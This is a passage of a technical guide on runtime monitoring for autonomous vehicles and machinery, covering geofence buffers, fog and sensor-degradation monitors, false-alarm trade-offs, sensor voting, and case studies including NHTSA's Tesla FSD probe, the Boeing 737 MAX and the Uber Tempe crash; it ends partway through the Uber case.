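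If the onboard check uses the same position estimate and map as the driving software, one error makes both fail. An independent check has its own receiver, its own copy of the boundary and a direct connection to the brakes. FOCA's rules show when the extra hardware is worthwhile. FOCA assumes that an off-the-shelf drone fails about once in 100 flight hours. In riskier surroundings, such as within 1 km of a crowd of about 20,000 people, the probability of leaving the operational volume (the flight geography plus the contingency volume) must be below one in 10,000 per flight hour. No single failure may send the drone beyond the ground-risk buffer either, and FOCA gives a geofencing failure as an example. Operators usually comply by adding a separate system that can cut the propulsion and is activated independently of the automatic flight control.

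They can also use a tether. Like a fence or a row of bollards, a tether works without measuring position, so errors in maps and satellite signals don't affect it. Physical restraints like these are the strongest option where they are practical, but a public street has to stay open to everyone else. The shuttle's team might put bollards at the entrance to the ambulance yard and rely on an independent check elsewhere.

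### Wrong maps, false positions and missing closures

Enforcement software that works perfectly can still enforce the wrong boundary if the map is wrong. DJI, a large drone maker, built its zones around airports from an international template and acknowledges that they did not always match the official data of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The buffer should include an allowance for small map errors, like FOCA's 1 m. If the surveyor's coordinates use a different reference system from the shuttle's and every point shifts by 1 m, the buffer must grow by 1 m. No reasonable buffer covers a street drawn on the wrong side of the boundary, so the team has to drive the boundary and compare it with the map, and do this again after each new map version.

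Position errors are harder because they change from minute to minute. The shuttle's 0.5 m allowance is ambitious for satellite positioning alone. FOCA's standard allowance is 3 m, which operators may reduce if they use correction signals from a ground station. Tall buildings near the station can block or reflect satellite signals, so the team should measure the error there rather than on an open test field.

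Spoofing, in which someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals, can produce any error the attacker chooses, so no fixed allowance is enough. To defend against it, the shuttle can compare its satellite position with other evidence, such as wheel rotation and mapped landmarks, and stop when they disagree by more than a set threshold. If that threshold is 2 m, a patient attacker can still push the measured position 2 m off without triggering a stop. The buffer should then use 2 m for $e$, even if the normal error is only 0.5 m.

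| Position error allowed for | Buffer at 40 km/h | Buffer at 20 km/h | Buffer at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m (normal error) | 21.5 m | 7.2 m | 2.9 m |
| 2 m (undetected spoofing) | 23.0 m | 8.7 m | 4.4 m |
| 3 m (FOCA's allowance) | 24.0 m | 9.7 m | 5.4 m |

A 3 m allowance for position error adds little to the buffer at 40 km/h but nearly doubles it at 10 km/h. Slowing down reduces the stopping distance but not the position error, so a team that relies on low speed near the boundary needs a more accurate positioning system.

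An accurate map can also go out of date within hours. DroneLife (2016) reported that DJI added temporary restrictions around wildfires to its drones' maps in 2016, with automatic updates. FOCA requires drone operators in Switzerland to check a daily bulletin of airspace restrictions. But if the shuttle downloads its map at 5 a.m. and a water main bursts at 10 a.m., a daily update leaves the closure off the map for 19 hours. On roads, Waymo's driverless taxis have entered closed freeway lanes. The shuttle's software can stop it from starting with a map more than a day old, and a dispatcher can send closures as they occur. Until the dispatcher hears of a closure, the shuttle's perception software has to recognise cones and barriers.

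### DJI's change from blocking to warning

DJI ran one of the most widely used enforced geofences for over a decade. Its drones compared their satellite position with a map of restricted zones and would not fly into them, although users with verified accounts could unlock some zones, according to Fortune (2015). DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its US flight apps would show the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot gets an alert but can fly on. DJI had begun the same change in the UK and several EU countries in January 2024.

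DJI's main reason is that aviation law makes the operator responsible for a flight. DJI argues that regulators have had more than ten years to make geofencing compulsory and have chosen other tools, such as Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight much as a number plate identifies a car. The company also says that a pilot could get instant official approval to fly near an airport and still have to wait for DJI to review an unlocking request by hand, which was a serious problem for emergency services. The new zones also use the FAA's own data, which removes the mismatch in the old map.

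The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) objects that pilots can bypass the warning, and doubts that all of them will follow the rules. It cites a recent collision between an unauthorised DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft. One collision is little evidence of the change's effect, particularly since even an enforced geofence could have prevented it only if the fire closure had been on its map. The more general objection is that Remote ID helps the authorities find a pilot who has already broken the rules, whereas a geofence could prevent the flight. DJI says it has seen no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but it gives no figures.

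DJI also says that its system was always educational and never an enforcement tool, which is hard to reconcile with its drones being blocked from entering a zone. The complaint about delays is more convincing, because errors in the map block flights when a boundary is enforced, and some of those flights were rescues. These problems don't justify replacing the shuttle's geofence with a warning, because the shuttle, unlike DJI's drones, has no pilot to decide whether to proceed.

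### EU rules for machinery without a driver

EU law is stricter about ground machines that work without a driver. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets rules for "autonomous mobile machinery". It excludes motor vehicles that fall under EU type approval, so it would not normally cover a road shuttle. It is more likely to cover a driverless tug that moves laundry around the hospital grounds.

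Under the regulation, the tug's movements must take account of the risks of the area where it is meant to work. Depending on the risk assessment, the manufacturer must also ensure that the tug works in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, that it carries devices to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or both. A geofence alone appears to satisfy neither requirement, since it keeps the tug in but doesn't keep people out or detect them.

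Where relevant, the tug also needs a supervisory function, through which a person receives information and alerts remotely. The supervisor need not watch all the time, but the tug must be unable to operate when the function is inactive. The function may only let the supervisor stop the tug, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only while the supervisor can see the tug's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are operational. The tug's control system must perform the safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. A steering failure must not affect safety, so a manufacturer who relies on a shallow angle to justify a narrow buffer would have to show what happens when the steering jams.

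The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. An official correction moved the date from 14 January, as IBF Solutions' table of dates shows, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave the corrected date in August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its text, given in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, alters three articles but leaves the rules on working areas and supervision unchanged. It also requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the annex containing those rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the tug detects people with a trained network that counts as a high-risk safety component, its manufacturer should expect new obligations within about 18 months of the regulation's start.

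## Detecting that conditions have left the envelope

The shuttle's geofence is a fixed line on a map, but fog, dusk and a dirty lens have no fixed position, so the shuttle's runtime monitors need other evidence to detect them. The monitors can use instruments that measure a condition directly, data sent by someone outside the vehicle, the vehicle's checks on its own sensors, or comparisons between current sensor data and the training data.

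### Four sources of evidence

Software compares the reading from a rain gauge or light sensor with a limit in the envelope. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call this ODD monitoring and note that engineers can verify and certify such rule-based checks. But most instruments measure conditions at the vehicle, not on the road ahead, and averaging adds a delay. The shuttle's rain limit is a one-minute average of 7.6 mm/h. If a cloudburst of 30 mm/h starts on a dry day, the average takes 15 seconds to pass that limit, and by then the shuttle has driven more than 150 m through the rain.

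Friction is harder to measure. A vehicle can estimate it by comparing wheel speed with road speed, because a tyre slips as it nears the limit of its grip. Tyres hardly slip in gentle driving, so the estimate may not reveal ice until the shuttle brakes hard.

Weather services and road authorities can report conditions on streets the shuttle has not reached yet, so a warning about ice on a bridge can keep it in the depot. But these reports miss small or sudden hazards. If a weather service updates its map every ten minutes, the shuttle can drive 6.7 km between updates. A lost connection is also easy to overlook, because the last message may have reported a clear road. Each message therefore needs an expiry time, after which the shuttle treats the condition as unknown.

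Self-diagnosis checks for a loss of performance, whatever the cause. If one patch of a camera image never changes while the vehicle moves, there is probably dirt on the lens. The shuttle can check its detection range against objects on its stored map. If the lidar normally picks up a certain lamp post at 50 m and today finds it only at 25 m, the range has probably halved. This check covers the road ahead, which a rain gauge can't do, but a lamp post is easier to detect than a pedestrian in a dark coat. Software that checks a camera image has only the degraded image to work with, so a lorry hidden by glare can look much like a bright, empty road.

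The last source of evidence is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. A simple one calculates a few properties of each image, such as brightness, and rejects images whose values were rare in training. It doesn't need a list of hazards, so it might flag volcanic ash even if nobody had thought of ash. It would probably not flag the mirrored shopfront, because a street with a mirror has ordinary brightness and contrast. Detecting the mirror requires a detector that interprets the scene, which Dario and colleagues describe as harder.

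A trained network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so Dario and colleagues add an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, which looks for signs that the network itself is making an error. Their version records the network's internal values during correct detections in training and flags any detection whose values fall outside the recorded ranges.

### A test on runway images

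Dario and colleagues tested operational design domain (ODD), out-of-distribution (OOD) and out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors on software that finds the runway in synthetic images from a landing aircraft. They discarded the training images that didn't comply with the envelope, which left 7,868 of 12,212. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 of these, covering 22 runways, and kept the rest for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered.

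The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, including whether it was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. It could not check the weather because the dataset had no weather data. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, irregularity of pixel values and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. Without any monitor, the detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

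| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images the detector had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which they take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The last column shows that the ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at predicting errors, since a monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20% of the time. The OMS monitor did almost twice as well as chance. This is a slightly unfair way to judge the ODD monitor, though, because its purpose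 is to keep the detector out of situations it was not designed for, even those it would have handled correctly.

A second experiment degraded the same images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. In the strongest artificial fog, the detector failed on 29.3% of the images. The OOD monitor caught nearly all of these errors, while the OMS monitor caught about a quarter. But the OOD monitor did so by rejecting 95% of all the foggy images, most of which the detector had handled correctly. Switching off in thick fog may well be the right policy, but a cheap fog sensor could trigger that. With frosted blur at medium strength, the detector's error rate rose to 38.6%, but the OOD monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors.

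Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many good images are not ready for safety-critical use. However, the monitors in the experiment evaluated each image separately. A vehicle receives a stream of images and can wait until several give the same result, which should remove some false alarms but takes time.

### From the first fog to a safe speed

The warning time is the total time it takes for a monitor to detect a condition after it appears, for further readings to confirm it, for an alert or action to begin, and for the machine to become safe. Suppose the shuttle drives at 40 km/h into a fog bank where the true optical range falls by 4 m every second. At that speed, it needs an optical range of 46 m to detect a pedestrian in time. Its fog sensor takes 1 s to register a change, the software waits another 2 s for confirmation, and the shuttle takes its usual 0.5 s to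 respond. It then brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s².

| Step | Time | True optical range | Optical range needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog reaches the warning level | 0 s | 60 m | 46 m |
| Sensor detects it | 1 s | 56 m | 46 m |
| Further readings confirm it | 3 s | 48 m | 46 m |
| Shuttle begins to brake | 3.5 s | 46 m | 46 m |
| Shuttle reaches 30 km/h | 5.4 s | 39 m | 30 m |

If the fog keeps thickening at this rate, the shuttle can continue to brake gently and stop after about 11 s, and it will have enough range throughout. The warning level of 60 m in the table is the true optical range. Because the sensor can read up to 20% too high, the warning has to start at a reading of

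$$V_{\text{warn}} = 1.2 \times (46 + 4 \times 3.5) = 72\ \text{m}$$

The envelope's limit is a reading of 60 m, so the early-warning margin is 12 m. Without the margin, a reading of 60 m could mean a true range of 50 m, and the true range would have fallen to 36 m by the time the shuttle began to brake. It would then detect a pedestrian at 18 m, when it needed to do so at 23 m.

The rate of 4 m per second has to come from records of fog on the shuttle's own route. No margin of this kind would be enough for a fog bank with a sharp edge, so the shuttle would depend on a warning from further ahead, such as the lamp-post check or a message from a vehicle that has just driven through.

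Readings also fluctuate, so if visibility hovers around 72 m, a single threshold would make the shuttle slow down and speed up every few seconds. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for returning to normal than for leaving it. The shuttle might slow down when the reading falls below 72 m and speed up only after it has stayed above 85 m for a minute. Waiting that minute delays the passengers slightly, but the shuttle is already at a safe speed. If it instead waited two seconds to confirm a reading before braking, it would travel another 22 m through fog before it began to slow. A team that wants steadier behaviour should therefore add the delay to the return first.

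### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a hazardous condition is present 1% of the time, and that a detector catches 95% of it and raises false alarms during 2% of the safe time. In 10,000 minutes of driving, 100 minutes are hazardous and the detector sounds in 95 of them. It also sounds in 198 of the 9,900 safe minutes. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} \approx 0.32$$

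About two in three alarms are therefore false, even though the detector seems accurate. An ordinary test may not reveal this. If half the test images contain the hazard, 98% of the same detector's alarms are correct. In a dry city where the hazard is present 0.1% of the time, fewer than 5% are correct.

Engineers can trade missed hazards against false alarms by moving the detector's threshold. The middle row below shows the detector just described, and the other two show invented settings for it. The counts are again for 10,000 minutes.

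| Threshold | Hazard caught | False-alarm rate | Hazardous minutes missed | Minutes of false alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 5% | 1 | 495 | 17% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| Tolerant | 80% | 0.5% | 20 | 50 | 62% |

Moving from the middle to the tolerant setting removes three quarters of the false alarms but quadruples the missed hazardous minutes. The operator immediately sees fewer complaints and late arrivals, but the additional misses are much harder to notice because most minutes in fog pass without anyone stepping into the road. Designers therefore get constant feedback in favour of the tolerant setting and very little against it until there is a crash.

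They can also keep the threshold the same and make the alarm less annoying by removing the sound or letting the driver dismiss the message. The detector's test results stay the same, but if drivers then respond to only 60% of the alarms, the system protects them in 57% of hazardous minutes instead of 95%.

To choose a threshold openly, the team has to say how bad a missed minute is compared with a minute of false alarm. Moving from the middle threshold to the tolerant one removes 148 minutes of false alarm but adds 15 missed minutes, so it is worthwhile only if a missed minute is less than about ten times as bad as a minute of false alarm. Moving from the middle threshold to the sensitive one adds 297 minutes of false alarm to avoid four missed minutes, which is worthwhile if a missed minute is more than about 74 times as bad.

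A milder response to the alarm can change this comparison. If the shuttle stops at every alarm, each minute of false alarm delays it by a minute. If it slows from 40 to 30 km/h instead, the delay is only 15 seconds, and the sensitive setting is worthwhile once a missed minute is about 19 times as bad as a minute's delay. This only works if 30 km/h is slow enough for the hazard. Where it is, a milder response seems much better than raising the threshold or muting the alarm.

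### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a monitor of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2024. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but despite its name it is a Level 2 system, so a human driver has to supervise it. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, reminded Tesla in an e-mail that it had told the agency FSD needs an attentive driver at all times.

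Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said at the time that radar had made the signal noisier, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. As part of the change, Tesla developed a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. It sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update.

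On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. On 17 October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). It covered about 2.4 million vehicles and four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the fatal crash.

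NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency's first set of questions, raised an issue specific to supervised systems. With FSD, the driver decides whether conditions are suitable, and the drivers in these crashes may not have known that this was up to them. A driver can see fog but cannot directly tell how much it impairs the cameras. The monitor's warning is supposed to provide that information.

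NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, at the close of the evaluation on 18 March 2026. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where the alert was missing or came too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

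According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even if it had prevented all three, the other six would still have happened. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in a companion notice with the same title. It extended the investigation to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, added six more recent incidents for review, and stated that its concern covered the updated detection system as well as the original. The alleged defect, described in 2024 as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, had by 2026 become the more specific failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

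Nine crashes among more than three million vehicles do not show that FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, and NHTSA has published no such comparison. The agency believes such crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying them consistently. Whatever the true count, an alert immediately before impact leaves the driver no time to act.

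Tesla says publicly that FSD is a partial automation system under the driver's supervision. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said it had developed "direct photon-counting", a way of using the camera signal that it claims eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Most of its detailed answers are not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asks NHTSA to keep the marked material secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use it.

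### NHTSA's questions to Tesla

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, is a good model for assessing a monitor. Most of its technical questions would apply to the shuttle with few changes, although an assessor of a driverless vehicle should ask about automatic actions instead of alerts.

| Ask for | What NHTSA requested | Why it matters |
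|---|---|---|
| Detection range | Maximum distances for detecting and for classifying objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | Determines the highest safe speed |
| Time intervals | From the obscurity coming into view to its recognition, from detection to alert, and from alert to disengagement | Determines the early-warning margin |
| Known gaps | Visibility conditions the system cannot recognise | Another monitor or an exclusion has to cover them |
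| Error counts | True and false positives and negatives, the threshold, and the reasons for any adjustment | Makes the threshold trade-off visible |
| Test data | Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test sets | Error counts from a handful of examples mean little |
| Alert changes | Colour, sound, duration, whether the driver can dismiss the alert, and the reasons for each change | A weaker alert reduces protection without changing the error counts |
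| False-alarm reductions | Every such change released since April 2023, with its effect on missed detections | Shows what the quieter system gave up |
| Public claims | Whether 15 public statements match the capabilities shown in testing or use | Drivers rely on what they believe the system can do |

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The reason is not public. It looks as if Tesla wanted to make the alarm less annoying, but it may also have had a good reason, since drivers who hear a chime at every patch of glare may stop listening to it. The letter rightly asks for the studies behind the change, because a team that muted an alarm for drivers' benefit should have measured whether they still responded.

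One public claim in the letter is Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed him would have little reason to watch for the conditions that the degradation detection is supposed to catch.

In the letter, NHTSA asked for mileage by driving mode but not by weather. An assessor should also ask how often each condition occurs on the road. Without knowing whether fog is present for 1% of the driving or 0.1%, the assessor cannot tell from a test set's error counts how many alarms will be false in service.

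Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on crash data, driver alerts and false-alarm reductions. The answers on detection range, time intervals, error counts and the reasons for the 2024 alert change were still due in August. NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before pursuing a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to mid-October and shows neither a recall nor a closure of EA26002.

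Tesla has kept changing the software in the meantime. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for a version that began to reach early-access users on 21 November. Tesla claims that this version handles speed better in bad weather and that its attention monitoring works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses. According to the notes, the monitoring is less strict in the faster driving profiles, where a late alert gives an inattentive driver even less distance to react.

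## Comparing sensors and acting when they disagree

Monitoring software can check a degraded camera image against a second sensor. The example shuttle has a camera and a lidar that both cover the street ahead, so its software can compare them many times a second. When they differ, the software has to determine whether the difference matters, which sensor is wrong, and how fast the shuttle may go in the meantime.

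### Kinds of disagreement

In the simplest kind of disagreement, two sensors detect the same object but give different values for a measurement such as its distance. If the camera software places a parked car at 18 m and the lidar places it at 24 m, the shuttle can use the shorter distance and lose very little.

It is harder to resolve a disagreement about whether an object is there at all, such as when only the camera detects a person at the kerb. The lidar's failure to detect the person is evidence that nobody is there only if the lidar had a clear view of that spot. If a lamp post blocked its view, the lidar provided no information. The software therefore needs to be able to mark each patch of road as occupied, free or unknown. If it stores "unknown" as "free", it will treat areas the sensor couldn't see as clear road.

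Sensors can also agree on an object's position but not on its class. The shuttle needs the same distance to brake for a bin as for a cyclist if either is in its path 15 m ahead. The class matters more at the edge of the road, because the software treats a bin as stationary.

A single sensor's reports can be inconsistent over time. The software may label the same object a pedestrian, then a bicycle, then unknown within two seconds. Each label may look plausible in its own frame, so checking one frame at a time does not reveal the inconsistency.

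Some disagreements arise because the sensors took their readings at different times or because one sensor is misaligned. At 40 km/h the shuttle moves 1.1 m in 0.1 s, so a camera image 0.1 s older than the lidar scan puts a stationary car 1.1 m too far away. A camera bracket twisted by 1° shifts an object 23 m ahead sideways by 0.4 m. The software has to correct for time and mounting position before comparing the readings.

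### Testing whether a difference is too large

The usual consistency test compares a reading with a prediction. Suppose the shuttle is driving at 40 km/h towards a parked car that was 30.0 m away at the last lidar scan. The next scan comes 0.1 s later, so the software predicts a distance of 28.9 m. It subtracts the prediction $\hat z$ from the new reading $z$ and divides by the error it would normally expect in that difference:

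$$d = \frac{|z-\hat z|}{\sqrt{\sigma_z^2+\sigma_{\hat z}^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_{\hat z}$ are the standard deviations of the errors in the reading and the prediction. If they are 0.1 m and 0.2 m, the expected error is 0.22 m. A reading of 28.5 m gives a score of 1.8, and a reading of 27.9 m gives 4.5. With a threshold of 3, the software accepts the first reading and rejects the second.

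The software can compare two sensors directly by using the second sensor's reading in place of the prediction. It can test several quantities at once, such as distance and sideways position, by comparing $r^{\top}S^{-1}r$ with a threshold, where $r$ is the vector of differences and $S$ is the matrix of their expected errors.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a healthy sensor exceeds a score of 3 about 0.27% of the time. At ten scans a second, that is a false alarm roughly every 37 seconds. If the software waits for three failures in a row and the errors in successive scans are independent, false alarms fall to about one every two months of driving. Waiting adds a delay of 0.2 s, in which the shuttle travels 2.2 m. Successive errors usually have common causes, such as the same wet surface, so false alarms would be more frequent than this and the team has to measure the actual rate.

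The expected errors matter as much as the threshold. A camera's distance error generally grows with distance, so a test that assumes the same expected error at every distance raises false alarms for distant cars and misses real faults close to the bumper.

The test is also poor at catching slow changes. Suppose the lidar's distance error grows by 1 cm with every scan. The software builds each prediction from earlier scans with nearly the same error, so every reading passes, and after ten seconds the distance is 1 m wrong. A sensor stuck at one value will also pass as long as the true value is steady. To catch these faults, the software needs a reference that doesn't depend on the suspect sensor, such as a mapped lamp post. It can also check whether the readings have lost the small fluctuations that a working sensor produces.

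### Two sensors and the Boeing 737 MAX

When two readings differ by too much, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. If the shuttle's wheel sensor gives 40 km/h and its satellite receiver gives 31 km/h, the wheels may be spinning on wet leaves or the receiver may be wrong. A designer still learns more by comparing the two readings than by using the wheel sensor alone.

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which lowered the nose when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but Boeing let MCAS rely on one and assumed that pilots could cope with a malfunction, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. An earlier MCAS, on Boeing's 767 tanker,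 had compared both sensors, according to HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On the first, Lion Air Flight 610, a repairer had miscalibrated the replacement angle-of-attack sensor and nobody had noticed. Comparing its readings with those of the aircraft's other sensor could have exposed the error. A cockpit alert was meant to warn of such disagreements, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, according to the FAA (2022).

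The revised software reads both sensors. If a wire breaks, the electronics detect the fault and mark that sensor's data as invalid, and MCAS continues with the other sensor. A bent or miscalibrated sensor is more dangerous because its circuit still works, so its wrong data count as valid. To catch these cases, the software compares the two readings. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it switches off MCAS and a related function for the rest of the flight.

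If the difference is smaller, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and its own previous output. For example, with a previous output of 3.0° and readings of 3.2° and 8.0°, the result is 3.2°. This keeps one high reading from pulling the result up, but it doesn't identify the faulty sensor. If the true angle then fell to 2.8° while the faulty sensor still read 8.0°, the output would remain at 3.2°.

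Boeing also limited the damage a wrong reading could do. MCAS can now act only once for each period of high angle of attack, and can move the stabiliser (the horizontal surface at the tail) by at most 2.5°. The FAA relies on this limit for the unlikely case that one sensor fails detectably and the other then gives wrong readings.

The shuttle can compare its two sensors as an airliner does, but it needs a different response when they disagree. An airliner can fly without MCAS because a pilot is at the controls, but a driverless shuttle at 40 km/h can't switch off obstacle detection and carry on. If it can't tell which sensor is right, it has to slow down or stop.

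### Three sensors and shared errors

With three sensors, the software can locate a fault by taking the majority. If three detectors each give a wrong answer 1% of the time and their errors are independent, two-out-of-three voting fails only when at least two are wrong together:

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

That is about 0.03%, or a thirtieth of a single detector's error rate. Suppose instead that a tenth of each detector's errors come from a cause that affects all three. The shared cause makes the vote fail 0.1% of the time. The independent errors, now 0.9% for each detector, add about 0.024%, so the vote fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as before. Using five detectors instead of three would reduce this only to about 0.10%, because adding detectors doesn't reduce the shared errors.

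Detectors can fail together even if they share no component. Suppose fog is present 5% of the time, and each detector is wrong 0.1% of the time in clear air and 18% of the time in fog. Each detector's average error rate is still about 1%. Even if the errors are independent within each kind of weather, the vote fails 0.43% of the time, almost always in fog. An engineer who took the 1% average from a test report and applied the formula would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 14.

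Most of an aircraft's sensors can be wrong at the same time, as happened on XL Airways Flight 888T. The Airbus A320, which had three angle-of-attack sensors, crashed into the sea near Perpignan during a check flight on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the fuselage without covering the sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, water entered at least two of them and froze while the aircraft was cruising. Both stuck at about 4°, a normal angle for that phase of flight. *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, confirms that they did not move again.

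The crew then tried to check the automatic stall protections. They slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet and waited for the protections to activate, but the blocked sensors prevented this. The third sensor still worked and triggered a stall warning at 99 knots, 62 seconds before the recordings ended.

*Interim Report* (2015), by the German accident investigators BFU, covers a later incident with the closely related A321 and explains how Airbus's logic can favour two blocked sensors. The flight computers compare each reading with the average of all three and reject one that is too far from it. As long as the first two sensors are accepted, the computers use only those two for later calculations. If two sensors freeze at 4.2° and 4.6° and the third correctly reads 1.0°, the average is 3.3°. The correct reading is the farthest from that average, so the computers may reject it.

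On that A321 flight, in November 2014, the frozen sensors caused the opposite failure. As the aircraft gained speed, the angle at which the protection starts fell to 4.2°, just below the frozen readings. The computers therefore pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was not close to stalling. It descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the captain stopped the descent. About a minute after the nose-down command began, the computers rejected the third sensor. The crew later switched off that sensor's data unit, which had no effect. They restored normal control only by switching off the unit for one of the frozen sensors. Airbus provisionally advised other crews to switch off two of the three units, which disables the protection.

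Another check on Flight 888T did expose the fault. The aircraft estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight and fuel used. When the estimates diverged, it displayed a message for the crew to check the weight. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reports the investigators' finding that the crew did not notice the message. Comparing a sensor with a different kind of measurement can therefore be more useful than adding another identical sensor, provided the comparison triggers an action or an alert that people will recognise.

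A system that detects a sensor fault also needs a safe way to respond. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes, and the flight computers correctly rejected the data. The Flight Safety Foundation describes how the computers then disengaged the autopilot and removed some protections. A startled pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

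### Braking if either sensor sees an obstacle, or only if both do

With two obstacle detectors, the designer has to choose whether to brake when only one reports an obstacle. Suppose each detector misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of checks when the path is clear, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector only | 1% | 0.1% |
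| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Brake only if both do | 1.99% | 0.0001% |
| Brake if two of three do | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

Suppose the shuttle meets 100 obstacles a day and checks clear road 10,000 times. Under the "either" rule, it brakes needlessly 20 times a day and misses one obstacle every 100 days. Under the "both" rule, it almost never brakes needlessly but misses two obstacles a day, more than it would miss with a single detector.

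Needless braking is also harmful because it can throw a standing passenger to the floor or cause a collision from behind. The either rule also misses more obstacles when the sensors share errors. If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, it misses about 0.11% of obstacles, more than ten times the figure in the table.

The shuttle can avoid some of this conflict when it has enough distance. It needs 23 m to stop from 40 km/h, including its margin. If one detector reports an obstacle at 40 m, the shuttle has about 1.5 s to collect more readings before it must brake fully, and it can slow gently during that time. At 23 m, it must brake fully on a single credible report. A fixed waiting period doesn't account for how the available time changes with distance.

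### How Uber's software discarded what it had seen

An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, after its sensors had been detecting her for 5.6 seconds. She was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road at night, away from any crossing. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the driving system recorded no sensor failure during the trip. Its software kept changing its classification of her:

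| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle, from radar | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object, from lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two paths above |
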